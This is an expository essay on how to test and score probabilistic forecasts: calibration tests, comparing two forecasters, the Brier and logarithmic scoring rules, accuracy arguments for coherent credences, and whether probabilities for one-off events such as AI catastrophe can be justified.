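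A tester could hide the outcomes until all the forecasts are in. This stops people from passing by these methods, because no set of forecasts suits both an entirely wet year and an entirely dry one. But it can also make experts fail. Suppose a single toss of a fair coin decides whether every day of the year is wet or every day is dry. An expert who does not learn the outcomes should forecast 0.5 every day, which produces the worst record such a forecast can have. Sandroni's theorem does not apply to this test, because the test fails a correct forecaster.

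Shmaya proved that an ignorant person can pass even tests that never have to reach a verdict, if the tester looks only at the forecasts people make as they go along. The proof covers a class that includes practically any test one could define. To do better, the tester can ask for the forecaster's whole system of probabilities at the start. In Pomatto's example about swans, the tester uses these probabilities to find a number *n* large enough that the forecaster gives a probability below ε to seeing *n* white swans first and a black one later. The forecaster fails only if this happens.

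Someone who knows the true probabilities will pass with probability above 1 − ε. An ignorant person may choose at random between several systems of probabilities, but each system has its own *n*. If the first black swan appears after the largest of these numbers, the person fails whichever system they chose. So no trick works on every sequence. But this is a weak test of knowledge, since anyone passes if a black swan appears early. Stronger versions exist, but they too may take forever to pass anyone.

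One can also relax the demand that every possible expert should pass. Stewart shows that when the tester has prior beliefs about which probabilities are true, effective tests are generally possible if experts may fail in cases the tester considers unlikely. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) limits experts to theories that people can learn from data. The expert has to name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. These restrictions are reasonable, but the tester has to know or assume something about the subject before the test begins.

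### Testing two forecasters together

An expert and someone who knows much less can both pass a frequency test. Suppose that on ten days Ann gives rain a probability of 0.9 and it rains on nine of them, and on another ten days she gives it 0.1 and it rains on one. Ben gives it 0.5 on all 20 days. It rains on ten of the 20, so Ann and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, although Ann plainly knows more.

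Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, compare how likely each forecaster said the actual outcomes were. Ann gave a probability of 0.9 to what happened on 18 of the days and 0.1 to what happened on the other two, while Ben always gave it 0.5. Multiplying the daily ratios gives

(0.9/0.5)<sup>18</sup> × (0.1/0.5)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 1,600.

Ann's forecasts therefore made the actual record about 1,600 times as probable as Ben's did.

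If Ann knows the true probabilities, Ben has little chance of beating her by a wide margin. Suppose the true probability of rain is *p* and Ben says *q*. The expected ratio of the probability Ben gave the actual outcome to the probability Ann gave it is then *p* × *q*/*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) = 1. So Ben can't expect to gain on her whatever he says, and the probability that his product is ever 20 times as large as hers is at most 1/20. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that such a test can identify the informed expert as reliably as one wishes within a fixed time, unless the other person's forecasts are almost always close to the true probabilities.

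They also explain why the earlier impossibility results no longer apply. Suppose a coin toss each evening sets the next day's chance of rain at either 0.9 or 0.1. For Ben, who can't see the coin, 0.5 is the correct forecast, so a tester who must never reject the truth has to pass him if he always says 0.5. But if Ann can see the coin, her forecasts show that Ben's 0.5 leaves out information.

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, instead extend calibration. Their *cross-calibration* test groups periods by the forecasts that both forecasters made. In the periods when one gives a rise in unemployment a probability of 40% and the other gives it 30%, the frequency of rises can't match both forecasts. If there are infinitely many such periods, at least one forecaster must fail the test. In the example of Ann and Ben, the test splits Ben's forecasts of 0.5 into a group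 with rain on 90% of the days and a group with rain on 10%.

An expert who knows the true probabilities is sure to pass this test, whatever the other forecaster does. The other forecaster will fail unless the true probabilities belong to a meagre set. A meagre set is small in Belot's topological sense, so this result should reassure people about as much as Belot's should worry them. Feinberg and Stewart also note that the time needed to expose an ignorant forecaster is finite but may have no fixed limit, which is a disadvantage compared with Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test.

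Comparing two forecasters' likelihoods always favours one of them, even if both are ignorant. A stricter form of cross-calibration can reject both, and two ignorant forecasters can pass it together only on a meagre set of outcomes. This holds only if they don't coordinate their random choices, because otherwise they could act as one person and use a method like Foster's. The stricter test also rejects some genuine experts, such as one whose correct forecasts lie just below the edge of a bin while the observed frequency approaches the edge.

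### What a failure and a pass justify

A failed test matters because of Dawid's theorem, which shows that coherent forecasters who learn each outcome can fail only if something happens to which they gave probability zero. The tester can point this out without a rival theory of the weather or a belief in chance. But the failure does not show which forecasts were bad or what the forecaster should have said instead.

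Definitively failing a frequency test takes infinitely many observations, which Dawid called a potentially serious difficulty in 2004. Kadane had asked in 1982 which finite record should persuade him that he was miscalibrated. A coherent forecaster who learns each outcome must assign a probability below 1 in 100 million to a gap of 0.1 or more between his average forecast and the observed frequency over 1,000 selected days. This bound does not assume independence. Such a gap would be strong evidence of miscalibration, even in a finite record. But no precise threshold separates a surprising record from a refutation, and the tester has to fix the selection rule in advance.

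A pass shows that people could have taken the forecasts at face value in the groups that the tester checked. This is true even if the forecaster used Foster's method, although someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella might then have done no better by following the forecasts than by always carrying one. A pass does not show that the forecaster's credences are true, or that the forecaster knows anything about the subject.

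How strongly a pass indicates knowledge depends on how the forecaster probably produced the forecasts. The impossibility results concern what people could do if they set out to pass, but hardly anyone forecasts by tracking excess and deficit scores. Many people who try to give honest credences are badly calibrated, so a good record from an ordinary forecaster is some evidence that they can judge how much they know. It is much weaker evidence when the forecaster's pay or reputation depends on passing. A forecaster who uses Foster's method can promise good calibration next year with more confidence than a meteorologist can, because the promise does not depend on understanding the weather.

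## Scoring each belief against what happened

One can compare a single credence with what happened, whereas comparing credences with frequencies requires a group of them. If one forecaster gives rain a 90% chance and another gives it 50%, the first is closer to the truth if it rains and the second if it stays dry. This comparison doesn't require knowing the true probability of rain or finding similar days.

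### The Brier score

The simplest measure of the distance between a credence *c* and an outcome *y* is |*y* − *c*|. A credence of 0.7 in rain is off by 0.3 if it rains and by 0.7 if it doesn't. But if this difference is the penalty, a forecaster can lower the expected penalty by exaggerating. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 who announces 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while one with the same credence who claims to be certain of rain expects only 0.3.

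The meteorologist Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, warned that scoring systems can lead forecasters to predict something other than what they think will happen. His solution, now called the *Brier score*, was to square the difference:

(*y* − *c*)².

A credence of 0.7 costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The best possible score is 0, for being certain and right, and the worst is 1, for being certain and wrong. (Brier added up the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so the figures in his paper are twice as large.)

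Suppose a forecaster has a credence of *b* in rain and announces *q*. The expected penalty is

*b*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *b*)*q*² = (*q* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is 0 only if *q* = *b*. Honest reporting therefore gives the lowest expected penalty, which makes the Brier score a *proper* scoring rule. For a forecaster with a credence of 0.7, these are the expected penalties:

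| Announced | Squared difference | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The calculation uses only the forecaster's own credence, so it works whether or not rain has a true probability.

### Accuracy as closeness to the truth

A proper rule gives people a reason to report their credences honestly, but it doesn't explain why they should want credences that are close to the outcomes. *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce 1998) argues that a degree of belief is accurate to the extent that it is close to the truth. Joyce uses Richard Jeffrey's distinction between guesses and estimates. Someone who guesses that a baseball player will get two hits in his next ten at-bats is equally wrong if he gets three or ten. As an estimate, two is much better if he gets three than if he gets ten. An estimate can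 also be a number that can't be exactly right, such as 3.27 hits. Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a statement's truth value, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so 0.7 can be a good estimate even though no statement is 70% true.

He then uses accuracy to explain what is wrong with incoherent credences. His starting point is a game devised by de Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage. A player receives a dollar and names one number for a statement and another for its negation. Once the truth is known, the player pays back the average of the two squared differences, in dollars. A player who names 0.6 and 0.2 pays

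- ½(0.4² + 0.2²) = 10 cents if the statement is true
- ½(0.6² + 0.8²) = 50 cents if it is false.

A player who names 0.7 and 0.3 pays 9 cents or 49 cents, in either case a cent less than a player who names 0.6 and 0.2. The lower pair adds up to 0.8, but coherent numbers must add up to 1. Raising both numbers equally until they add up to 1 always saves a quarter of the square of the shortfall, here 0.2²/4 = $0.01.

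De Finetti concluded that anyone who cares about money will name coherent numbers. Joyce argues from accuracy instead. He proves that if a measure of inaccuracy meets six conditions, then for every incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth however things turn out. Incoherent people therefore have less accurate beliefs than they could have, even if they never bet. But the theorem doesn't favour one coherent set over another. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 in a claim and its negation are coherent, and so are 0.01 and 0.99, and only the outcome shows which pair was closer to the truth.

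Most of Joyce's conditions are mild. One is that moving a credence closer to the truth, with the others unchanged, always improves accuracy. A more debatable condition concerns compromises. Suppose one person's credences in two statements are off by 0 and 0.4, and another person's are off by 0.4 and 0. Credences halfway between theirs are off by 0.2 on both statements, and Joyce requires these to be more accurate than either person's. With squared differences they are, because the total falls from 0.16 to 0.08. With absolute differences the total is 0.4 in all three cases, so Joyce's condition rules out that measure.

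He justifies the condition by saying that people shouldn't be able to lose accuracy by changing their credences and then get it all back by making the same change again. This explains why the halfway credences shouldn't be worse, but not why they have to be better.

The choice of measure can change whose beliefs count as more accurate, as an example from Levinstein's *Accuracy Uncomposed* shows. An urn contains a red, a green and a white ball, and someone draws one. Alice gives each colour a credence of 1/3. Bob gives each colour 0, which is incoherent because one of them must come up. Whichever ball is drawn, Alice's absolute differences from the truth add up to 4/3 and Bob's to 1, so Bob is closer. If the differences are squared, Alice's total is 2/3 and Bob's is still 1, so Alice is closer. Levinstein argues that people who defend coherence in terms of accuracy have not yet given a convincing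 reason to prefer squared differences.

### What an average score contains

A forecaster's average Brier score depends partly on calibration and partly on other things, which Murphy separated in 1973. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives the result by comparing three sets of forecasts. Take again the record in which 11 of 20 forecasts at 0.7 and 9 of 10 forecasts at 0.9 came true:

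1. The forecasts as issued have an average score of 0.21.
2. If each credence is replaced with the frequency in its group, so that 0.7 becomes 0.55, the score is 0.195.
3. If every credence is replaced with the overall frequency of truths, or *base rate*, which is 2/3, the score is 0.222.

The forecaster lost 0.015 through poor calibration, the difference between the first two scores. The difference between the last two, 0.027, is the *resolution*, which measures how well the forecaster separated statements that were likely to be true from those that were less likely. The third score, 0.222, measures the variability of the outcomes. The general formula is

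average score = Σ (*n*/*N*)(*f* − *c*)² − Σ (*n*/*N*)(*f* − *f*<sub>0</sub>)² + *f*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *f*<sub>0</sub>),

where each sum runs over the groups of equal credences. A group has *n* of the *N* statements, a credence of *c* and a frequency of *f*, and *f*<sub>0</sub> is the base rate. For the record of 30, this gives 0.015 − 0.027 + 0.222 = 0.21. Most of the score comes from the variability of the outcomes, and the forecaster did only slightly better than someone who said 2/3 every time. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) explains that every proper scoring rule allows a similar split.

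Someone who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated, as Ben was when he said 0.5 on each of 20 days, ten of them wet. Ann, who said 0.9 on ten of those days and 0.1 on the other ten, was perfectly calibrated too. The variability of the outcomes is 0.25 for both. Ben's resolution is 0, so his score is 0.25. The frequency of wet days in each of Ann's groups differs from the base rate by 0.4, so her resolution is 0.16 and her score is 0.09. The Brier score therefore distinguishes the two forecasters, while calibration error doesn't. As *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out, it isn't difficult to produce calibrated forecasts if they don't have to be informative.

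A third forecaster, Carla, separates the days as well as Ann does but says 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. Her calibration term is 0.04 and her score is 0.13, much better than Ben's. Someone who knows her record can also correct her forecasts by reading 0.7 as 0.9. Ben's forecasts are the same every day, so no such correction would help. Zhu and Ebert say that, for weather forecasts in general, statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration but can't improve resolution.

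Recalibrating a model can make its forecasts worse. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) re-examined a method that Gupta and Ramdas had praised for its low calibration error. It sorts a model's probabilities into bins and replaces each one with the observed frequency in its bin. Resin applied it to seven image classifiers, which give a probability to each class an image might belong to. On a set of images with ten classes, the average calibration term fell from 0.00063 to 0.00009, but the Brier score rose from 0.0078 to 0.0183 and the share of images misclassified rose from 5% to 11%. Another method, which fits a smooth rising curve and so avoids giving many different probabilities the same value, improved calibration less but lowered the Brier score slightly.

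### Whether accuracy includes calibration

Van Fraassen thought that calibration could do for credences what truth does for theories. Joyce replies with an example in which several people have credences in the same four statements, two of them true and two false. The last row adds their Brier scores:

| | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 (true) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
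| Statement 2 (true) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Statement 3 (false) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Statement 4 (false) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.13 |
| Average Brier score | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.13 |

The second person is closer to the truth than the first on every statement, but only the first is perfectly calibrated.

Joyce then supposes that the third person has strong evidence for the first two statements and learns that exactly two of the four are true, but not which two. The sensible response is to stay confident in the first two and lower confidence in the other two almost to 0. But someone who cared only about calibration would ignore the evidence and lower confidence in the first two to 0.5, because this guarantees a calibration error of 0.

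The example shows that calibration is not the whole of accuracy, but it may still be part of it, as Pettigrew has proposed. On his earlier account, any legitimate measure of inaccuracy is a weighted sum of two parts, one for miscalibration and one for the inaccuracy that would remain after recalibration. Levinstein objects that how we assess one belief would then depend on the person's other beliefs. If someone has just two credences, 0.9 in rain on Monday and 0.9 in rain on Tuesday, and it rains only on Monday, the recalibrated credence is 0.5 for each day. It is hard to see why 0.5 should matter for assessing the credence about Monday.

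*Consequences of Calibration* (Williams and Pettigrew 2023) starts from a weaker assumption, taken from Frank Ramsey. Suppose Sally has ten toadstools, seven of them wholesome. She has no reason to treat them differently, so she must have the same credence for each that it is wholesome. Ramsey held that her best credence is then 0.7, the share that are wholesome. A measure of accuracy passes what Williams and Pettigrew call the *Calibration Test* if, whenever someone must have the same credence in every statement in a set, the best credence by that measure is the share of the statements that are true.

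They prove that if a measure adds up a separate penalty for each belief, and the penalties change continuously, it passes the test exactly when it is proper. Sally's total Brier penalty with a credence of *q* is

7(1 − *q*)² + 3*q*².

Sally's total penalty is 2.1 if *q* is 0.7, 2.5 if it is 0.5 and 3 if it is 1. Each total is ten times the corresponding penalty in the earlier table for a forecaster with a credence of 0.7. This is because Sally's average penalty per toadstool is 0.7 times the penalty for a true statement plus 0.3 times the penalty for a false one, which is also that forecaster's expected penalty for announcing *q*. So 0.7 is the best credence for Sally if and only if honesty is best for the forecaster. The same reasoning works for every fraction, and continuity extends it to all other numbers.

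This gives the reason Joyce's argument lacked for rejecting absolute differences. Sally's absolute differences add up to 4.2 if she says 0.7 but only to 3 if she says 1, so she would score better on a measure based on them by being certain that every toadstool is wholesome.

Williams and Pettigrew also avoid Joyce's objection, because their test only compares people who each give one credence to every statement, so it doesn't rank Joyce's first person above the second. By an earlier theorem, every measure that passes the test under their assumptions always favours credences closer to the truth, and so ranks the second person higher.

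They suggest that accuracy may be a special case of calibration. If Sally learns to tell two kinds of toadstool apart, her best credences match the frequency within each kind. If she treats every toadstool separately, each is its own group, and the best credences are 1 and 0. This is an attractive way to reconcile the two ideas, but the frequency is the best credence only for someone who treats the cases alike, so it doesn't make 0.7 correct for any particular toadstool.

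Requiring a scoring rule to be proper still leaves a choice between rules, which can disagree. The logarithmic rule, another popular one, sets the penalty at minus the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so it favours whoever has the higher product of these probabilities. Suppose two events both happen. One forecaster gave each of them 0.35, and another gave them 0.1 and 0.99. The second does better under the Brier rule, with a lower total score of 0.81 against 0.845. But the first does better under the logarithmic rule, with a higher product of 0.1225 against 0.099. Both rules encourage honesty, so one needs some other reason to decide which forecaster was further from the truth.

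### Reasonable credences with bad scores

If an event fails to happen, a person who had excellent reasons for a credence of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.81, while someone who chose 0.2 on a whim gets only 0.04. Joyce intends these penalties to measure accuracy, which he holds depends only on a person's credences and on what is true. They would seem unfair as a judgment of the two people, because they don't depend on how well the evidence supported each credence. A well-supported credence can be inaccurate, just as a well-supported full belief can be false.

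One might object that some false beliefs are closer to the truth than others. Joyce imagines that Copernicus believed the earth's orbit was circular just as firmly as Kepler believed it was elliptical. Both beliefs get the same penalty because both were false, since the moon and the other planets pull the earth slightly off an ellipse. Joyce replies that Kepler's belief was better because it supported many true ones, such as the belief that the earth's average distance from the sun differs between seasons, and these would improve his overall score. This answer is plausible for astronomers, but it means that the score of a single belief can leave out much of what was good about it.

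Scoring against outcomes also works for a digit of pi that nobody has computed. A person who gives each of the ten digits a credence of 0.1 will get a Brier penalty of 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.9. Someone who picks a digit on a whim and feels certain of it gets a penalty of 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong. A lucky guess still has no error, as it did when chance was the target. But a person with credences of 0.1 expects a penalty of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from such a guess, and so has a good reason not to make it.

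### Choosing a benchmark

A Brier score means little unless you know how hard the questions were. In a desert where it rains on 1% of days, a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.01 every day has an average score of about 0.01. That is much lower than Ann's 0.09, even though Ann can tell wet days from dry ones and the desert forecaster can't.

The usual remedy is to compare forecasters with a benchmark on the same questions, such as the base rate. Ann's score is 64% lower than the 0.25 she would get by always stating the base rate, while the desert forecaster does no better than the base rate. Brier made the same comparison for ten actual rain forecasts. On the version of the score used here, which is half of Brier's, the forecasts scored 0.095, and stating the base rate of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.21.

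Siegert warns that the base rate is often too easy a benchmark. He scored forecasts of average summer temperatures in Europe from 1983 to 2009, using an extension of the Brier score to quantities, and found an average penalty of 0.138. A benchmark that used the same distribution of temperatures every year scored 0.22, and one that also took the previous summer into account scored 0.18. The forecasts were 37% better than the first benchmark but only 23% better than the second. Someone who states the usual frequency of rain for each month may likewise beat the yearly base rate without knowing anything about a particular day. People who score beliefs one at a time usually need a reference class to judge whether a penalty is large, even though they can calculate it without one.

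### Ignorance and randomness

Let *p*\*(*x*) be the best prediction for a case with features *x*, which is the average outcome among cases with those features. The expected squared error of a forecast *p* is the average squared distance between *p* and *p*\* plus the average squared distance between the outcome *y* and *p*\*. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) derives this by writing *y* − *p* as (*y* − *p*\*) − (*p* − *p*\*) and squaring it. The cross term averages 0 because *p*\* is the average outcome for each set of features. One might call the first part ignorance and the second randomness.

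But the dividing line depends on which features one includes. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with the same numbers as Ann's and Ben's. A forecaster always says 0.5, although the probability is 0.9 in half of the cases and 0.1 in the other half. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated but loses 0.16 by ignoring the difference. The remaining 0.09 of the total 0.25 loss is irreducible only for people who know no more about a case than which half it belongs to. If some further fact settled every outcome, the 0.09 would also be due to ignorance. The paper adds a term for this possibility, which measures how far the best prediction from the known features is from the objective chance.

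With a single outcome per case, the data may not show how much of the score belongs in each part. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns many X-ray scans a 50% probability of showing a bone that needs a cast. The scans might all be ambiguous, or half might clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't, but the model can't tell which are which. With one label per scan, half of the labels are "cast" in either case.

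If two doctors label each scan independently, they will disagree about half of the ambiguous scans but none of the clear ones. Ahdritz and colleagues use repeated labels of this kind to estimate how much of a model's uncertainty comes from the cases themselves. The method works when people can collect several independent answers, but they acknowledge that a patient's health outcome happens only once. A forecast of rain for tomorrow can also be checked against only one outcome.

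More ordinary data doesn't solve the problem. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) considers ranges guaranteed, at a chosen confidence level, to contain an individual's probability given that person's features. If no two cases are exactly alike and researchers assume nothing else about how features relate to outcomes, the ranges can't shrink to a point, however many outcomes they observe. Researchers can narrow the ranges by assuming, for example, that similar patients have similar risks, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

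### Error or bad luck in a single case

When an event with a credence of 0.9 fails to happen, the penalty of 0.81 measures how far the credence was from the truth. If error means inaccuracy, this is an error in that single belief. But the penalty doesn't show that the person should have had a different credence given the evidence available. Someone with a credence of 0.9 already gave a 0.1 probability to receiving this penalty.

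Comparing two people on the same question doesn't remove luck from their scores. Suppose Ann says 0.9 and Ben says 0.6, and that 0.9 is the best prediction given everything either of them knows. If the event happens, Ann's penalty is lower than Ben's by 0.15. If it doesn't, hers is higher by 0.45. On average she does better by 0.9 × 0.15 − 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.09, which is the square of Ben's distance from 0.9. But she has a 10% chance of getting the worse score on a single question.

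Over 20 independent questions of this kind, Ann's total will be worse than Ben's only if at least six of the events fail to happen, which has a probability of about 1%. The person with the better credences is therefore much more likely to get the better score over a longer record. The record still doesn't show which of Ann's individual penalties were due to bad luck.

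## Judging beliefs about events that happen once or cannot be checked

It took about 20 questions with known outcomes to show whether Ann or Ben had the better credences. People also have credences about whether two particular countries will go to war this year, whether anyone will land on Mars before 2050 and whether AI will cause a global catastrophe. The war question will be settled only once, the Mars question may not be settled for decades, and nobody could score the AI forecasts if AI killed everyone. Judging these credences today requires indirect evidence, most commonly the forecaster's record on other questions.

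### Whether a good record carries over to a new subject

Suppose a forecaster has given a credence of 5% to each of 100 statements about elections and company mergers, and 5 of them came true. The same forecaster now gives 5% to a war between two countries. The record supports this number only if

E[*y* | 5% forecast about a war] = E[*y* | 5% forecast about an election or merger].

In words, 5% forecasts must come true equally often on both subjects. The 100 outcomes provide direct information only about the right-hand side. They give only a rough estimate of it, because 5 true forecasts in 100 are consistent with any long-run rate from about 2% to 11%.

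The equation can fail even if the forecaster is honest and skilled. Suppose the forecaster says 5% whenever an event would surprise them to a certain degree. They have learned from years of elections that results this surprising happen about one time in twenty. Wars that would surprise them just as much might happen 1% or 15% of the time, but the forecaster has had no feedback from which to learn the rate.

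Good forecasters plausibly have general habits that help with any subject, such as looking up how often similar things have happened and doubting their first impressions. Researchers can test this by checking whether people who are calibrated on elections are also calibrated on epidemics or exchange rates. But they can only run the test on subjects where outcomes arrive fairly soon, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes in a way they can't with a landing on Mars in 2050.

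Höltgen thinks that good calibration in the past gives some reason, however small, to rely on a method's next prediction. But people make few decisions as serious as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, and he thinks it is too much to hope that predictions will be calibrated over so few cases. He suggests that more caution may be sensible in such cases than in everyday decisions, where gains and losses average out. Past calibration gives a doctor who applies a familiar method to one more patient more reason to rely on it than it gives a forecaster who switches from predicting mergers to predicting wars, because the new patient more closely resembles the past cases.

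### How many cases a small probability needs

Records are least useful for checking very small probabilities. If an event has a probability *p* in each of *n* independent cases, the probability that it never happens is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When an event has not happened in *n* cases, one can exclude, at 95% confidence, every value of *p* that makes this result less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

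(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the borderline is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A hundred cases without an occurrence therefore rule out only rates above about 3%. Supporting a claim that the rate is no more than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such cases. A thousand are not enough, because the chance of seeing no occurrence in them is 37% if the rate is 1 in 1,000 and still 14% if the rate is twice that.

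It takes fewer cases to show that a small credence is much too low than to show that it is much too high. If someone says 1 in 1,000 and the event happens twice in 100 independent cases, the probability of two or more occurrences, by the forecaster's own number, was only about 0.5%. If someone says 1% when the rate is 0.1%, it would typically take about 300 cases before the lack of occurrences counted clearly against them.

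If a forecaster gives a credence of 1% to events that happen 0.1% of the time, the exaggeration barely worsens their Brier score. It adds an average of 0.009², or about 0.00008, to the penalty on each question, while a single credence of 0.7 in a false statement adds 0.49, about 6,000 times as much. A forecaster could therefore overstate every rare risk tenfold and still have one of the best average scores in a competition.

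Three thousand independent cases are hard to find outside fields such as medicine and engineering. For example, watching 100 pairs of countries for 30 years would give 3,000 pair-years, but these would not be independent, because a single world crisis could start several wars at once.

### Alexander's defence

Scott Alexander's blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that people should give probabilities to one-off events. It responds to critics who accept that a ball drawn from an urn with 400 white balls and 600 black ones has a 40% probability of being white, because anyone can draw balls and count. But they think a person who gives a 45% probability to a landing on Mars before 2050 has made the number up.

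Alexander first argues that numbers are clearer than words. Experts might call it "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050, and say the same about the Andromeda galaxy, although reaching Andromeda would require completely new physics. Space agencies might also plan differently for a 5% chance of reaching Mars than for a 25% chance, but "unlikely" could mean either.

He then answers the objection that people know too little about such events to give a number. A person should give heads 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin that is biased in an unknown direction. The number describes how likely the person considers each outcome, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

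These are good reasons to express credences as numbers. But they don't show that any particular number is better than another, since a clear statement can still be wrong. For this Alexander turns to Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters. Suppose they had said that President Joe Biden had a 17% chance of being impeached. According to Alexander, this number would have had several valuable properties:

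- Things to which the team gives 17% happen about 17% of the time.
- Prediction markets and other good forecasters would arrive independently at a similar number.
- The number would rise or fall by a sensible amount as news came in.
- An oil trader who relied on such numbers would do better in the long run than one who used random numbers or always added 5%.

Alexander thinks it is natural to call a number with these properties the chance of the event. He offers the word "shmrobability" to anyone who objects on metaphysical grounds. He gives his own shmrobabilities as 66% for people landing on Mars before 2050 and 20% for AI destroying all humans before 2100.

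The argument is strong for impeachment, because Samotsvety has answered many questions about politics and could check the answers. It is much weaker for the other two numbers. Calibration and the trader's profits depend on a long series of outcomes, and no such series exists for the destruction of humanity. To rely on 20% as they would on Samotsvety's 17%, readers have to assume that forecasting skill carries over from politics to AI. Alexander accepts that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars or impeachment, but he thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

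### Objections about AI catastrophe

*Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, an episode of the podcast *Increments*, responds to each of Alexander's arguments and disputes, among other things, his claim that a person with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. The number depends on how one lists the possibilities, as it does with the results of two coin tosses. Someone who counts accidental destruction, deliberate destruction and no destruction has three possibilities, which can't all have a probability of 50%.

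This barely weakens Alexander's case, because he then says that everyone knows something relevant, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world. But this evidence is hard to turn into a number. If 300 technologies had been developed and none had destroyed the world, the 3/*n* rule would seem to rule out a risk above 1% for a typical technology. Alexander points out that AI is not typical, since it is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts. The number of technologies that have destroyed the world may also be uninformative, because people can only count them in a world that has survived, where the count will always be zero.

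The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe such estimates as speculation disguised by "pseudo-quantification". They accept that governments may have to act before they have concrete evidence, but point out that governments also have to set priorities, and give little attention to threats such as an alien invasion. Their objection covers forecasts of long-run, unique or rare events, except those about purely physical systems. The exception makes sense because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from laws tested on other objects, and nobody has comparable laws for how societies will use AI.

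*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, explains why more data might not help in estimating the risk of extinction from AI. Researchers can fit a trend to deaths from terrorist attacks and extend it to larger attacks. Too few people have died because of AI to establish such a trend, and one would probably imply a very low risk of extinction. But the trend would describe current AI, and people are worried about systems that don't exist yet.

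*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that probabilities can complement other tools such as scenario planning. It also argues that they make forecasters accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. Such tracking works for progress, which people can observe every year. It helps in judging forecasts of catastrophe only if those who predict progress well also predict catastrophe well.

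Some critics would do without numerical probabilities. Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, recommends proposing ideas, criticising them for as long as the importance of the decision warrants, and acting on the one that best survives. Criticism can expose a bad argument for a 20% risk. But if the arguments for two dangers both survive criticism and a government can afford to deal with only one, it needs some view about which is more likely.

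The critics are right that nobody has shown these probabilities to be reliable. How much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and would prevent a loss of £1,000 billion. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the probability of the loss is above 0.1%, so a forecaster who says 1% and one who says 20% should both support it. If the precaution costs £100 billion, the threshold is 10%, and the two forecasters will disagree, with no track record that could show which of them to trust.

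### Justifying a credence by the method behind it

Philosophers have a more general version of the argument from track records. *Reliabilists* hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable method, one that usually produces true beliefs. Careful observation is reliable, unlike wishful thinking. A credence of 5% is neither true nor false, so reliabilists must define reliability differently for credences.

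In *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, Dunn defines a method's reliability in terms of calibration. The definition covers both the credences the method has produced and those it would have produced in similar circumstances. The method is perfectly reliable if, among all the propositions given a particular credence, the proportion that are true equals that credence.

Dunn includes the imaginary cases to rule out luck. He describes a professor who lies to the first, third and fifth students who ask a question each day, and tells the truth to the second, fourth and sixth. Jane believes whatever the professor says, and by luck she has always asked on an even-numbered turn. All her beliefs are true, but her method isn't reliable, because she could easily have asked one turn earlier. A forecaster's 5 truths in 100 might be lucky in the same way.

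In *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, Tang argues that a person's credence of 0.9 is justified if beliefs based on the same kind of evidence would be true about 90% of the time, and if the person has no further evidence that would change this figure. Under the second condition, for example, someone who is confident that there is an elephant in the room because they see one is not justified if they are ignoring a memory of taking a drug that causes hallucinations of elephants.

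Tang applies this to an event that could only happen once. Ida hears her biology teacher say that Darwin was born in 1809, and gives this a credence of 0.9. She also hears many other claims about Darwin from the same teacher. If about 90% of the claims to which she gives a credence of 0.9 are true, her credence about the birth may be justified. A credence about a particular war could be justified in the same way, by how often similar evidence leads to true conclusions about other matters.

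#### Why a reliable method is worth having

Pettigrew (2018), in *What is justified credence?*, argues that Dunn's and Tang's accounts, suitably adjusted, count the same credences as justified, and that neither explains why anyone should want such credences. A credence could match many numbers, such as the proportion of people with the same evidence who share the belief. Dunn and Tang choose the frequency of truths but don't say why matching it is valuable. Calibration alone can't be the reason, because people who know nothing can achieve it.

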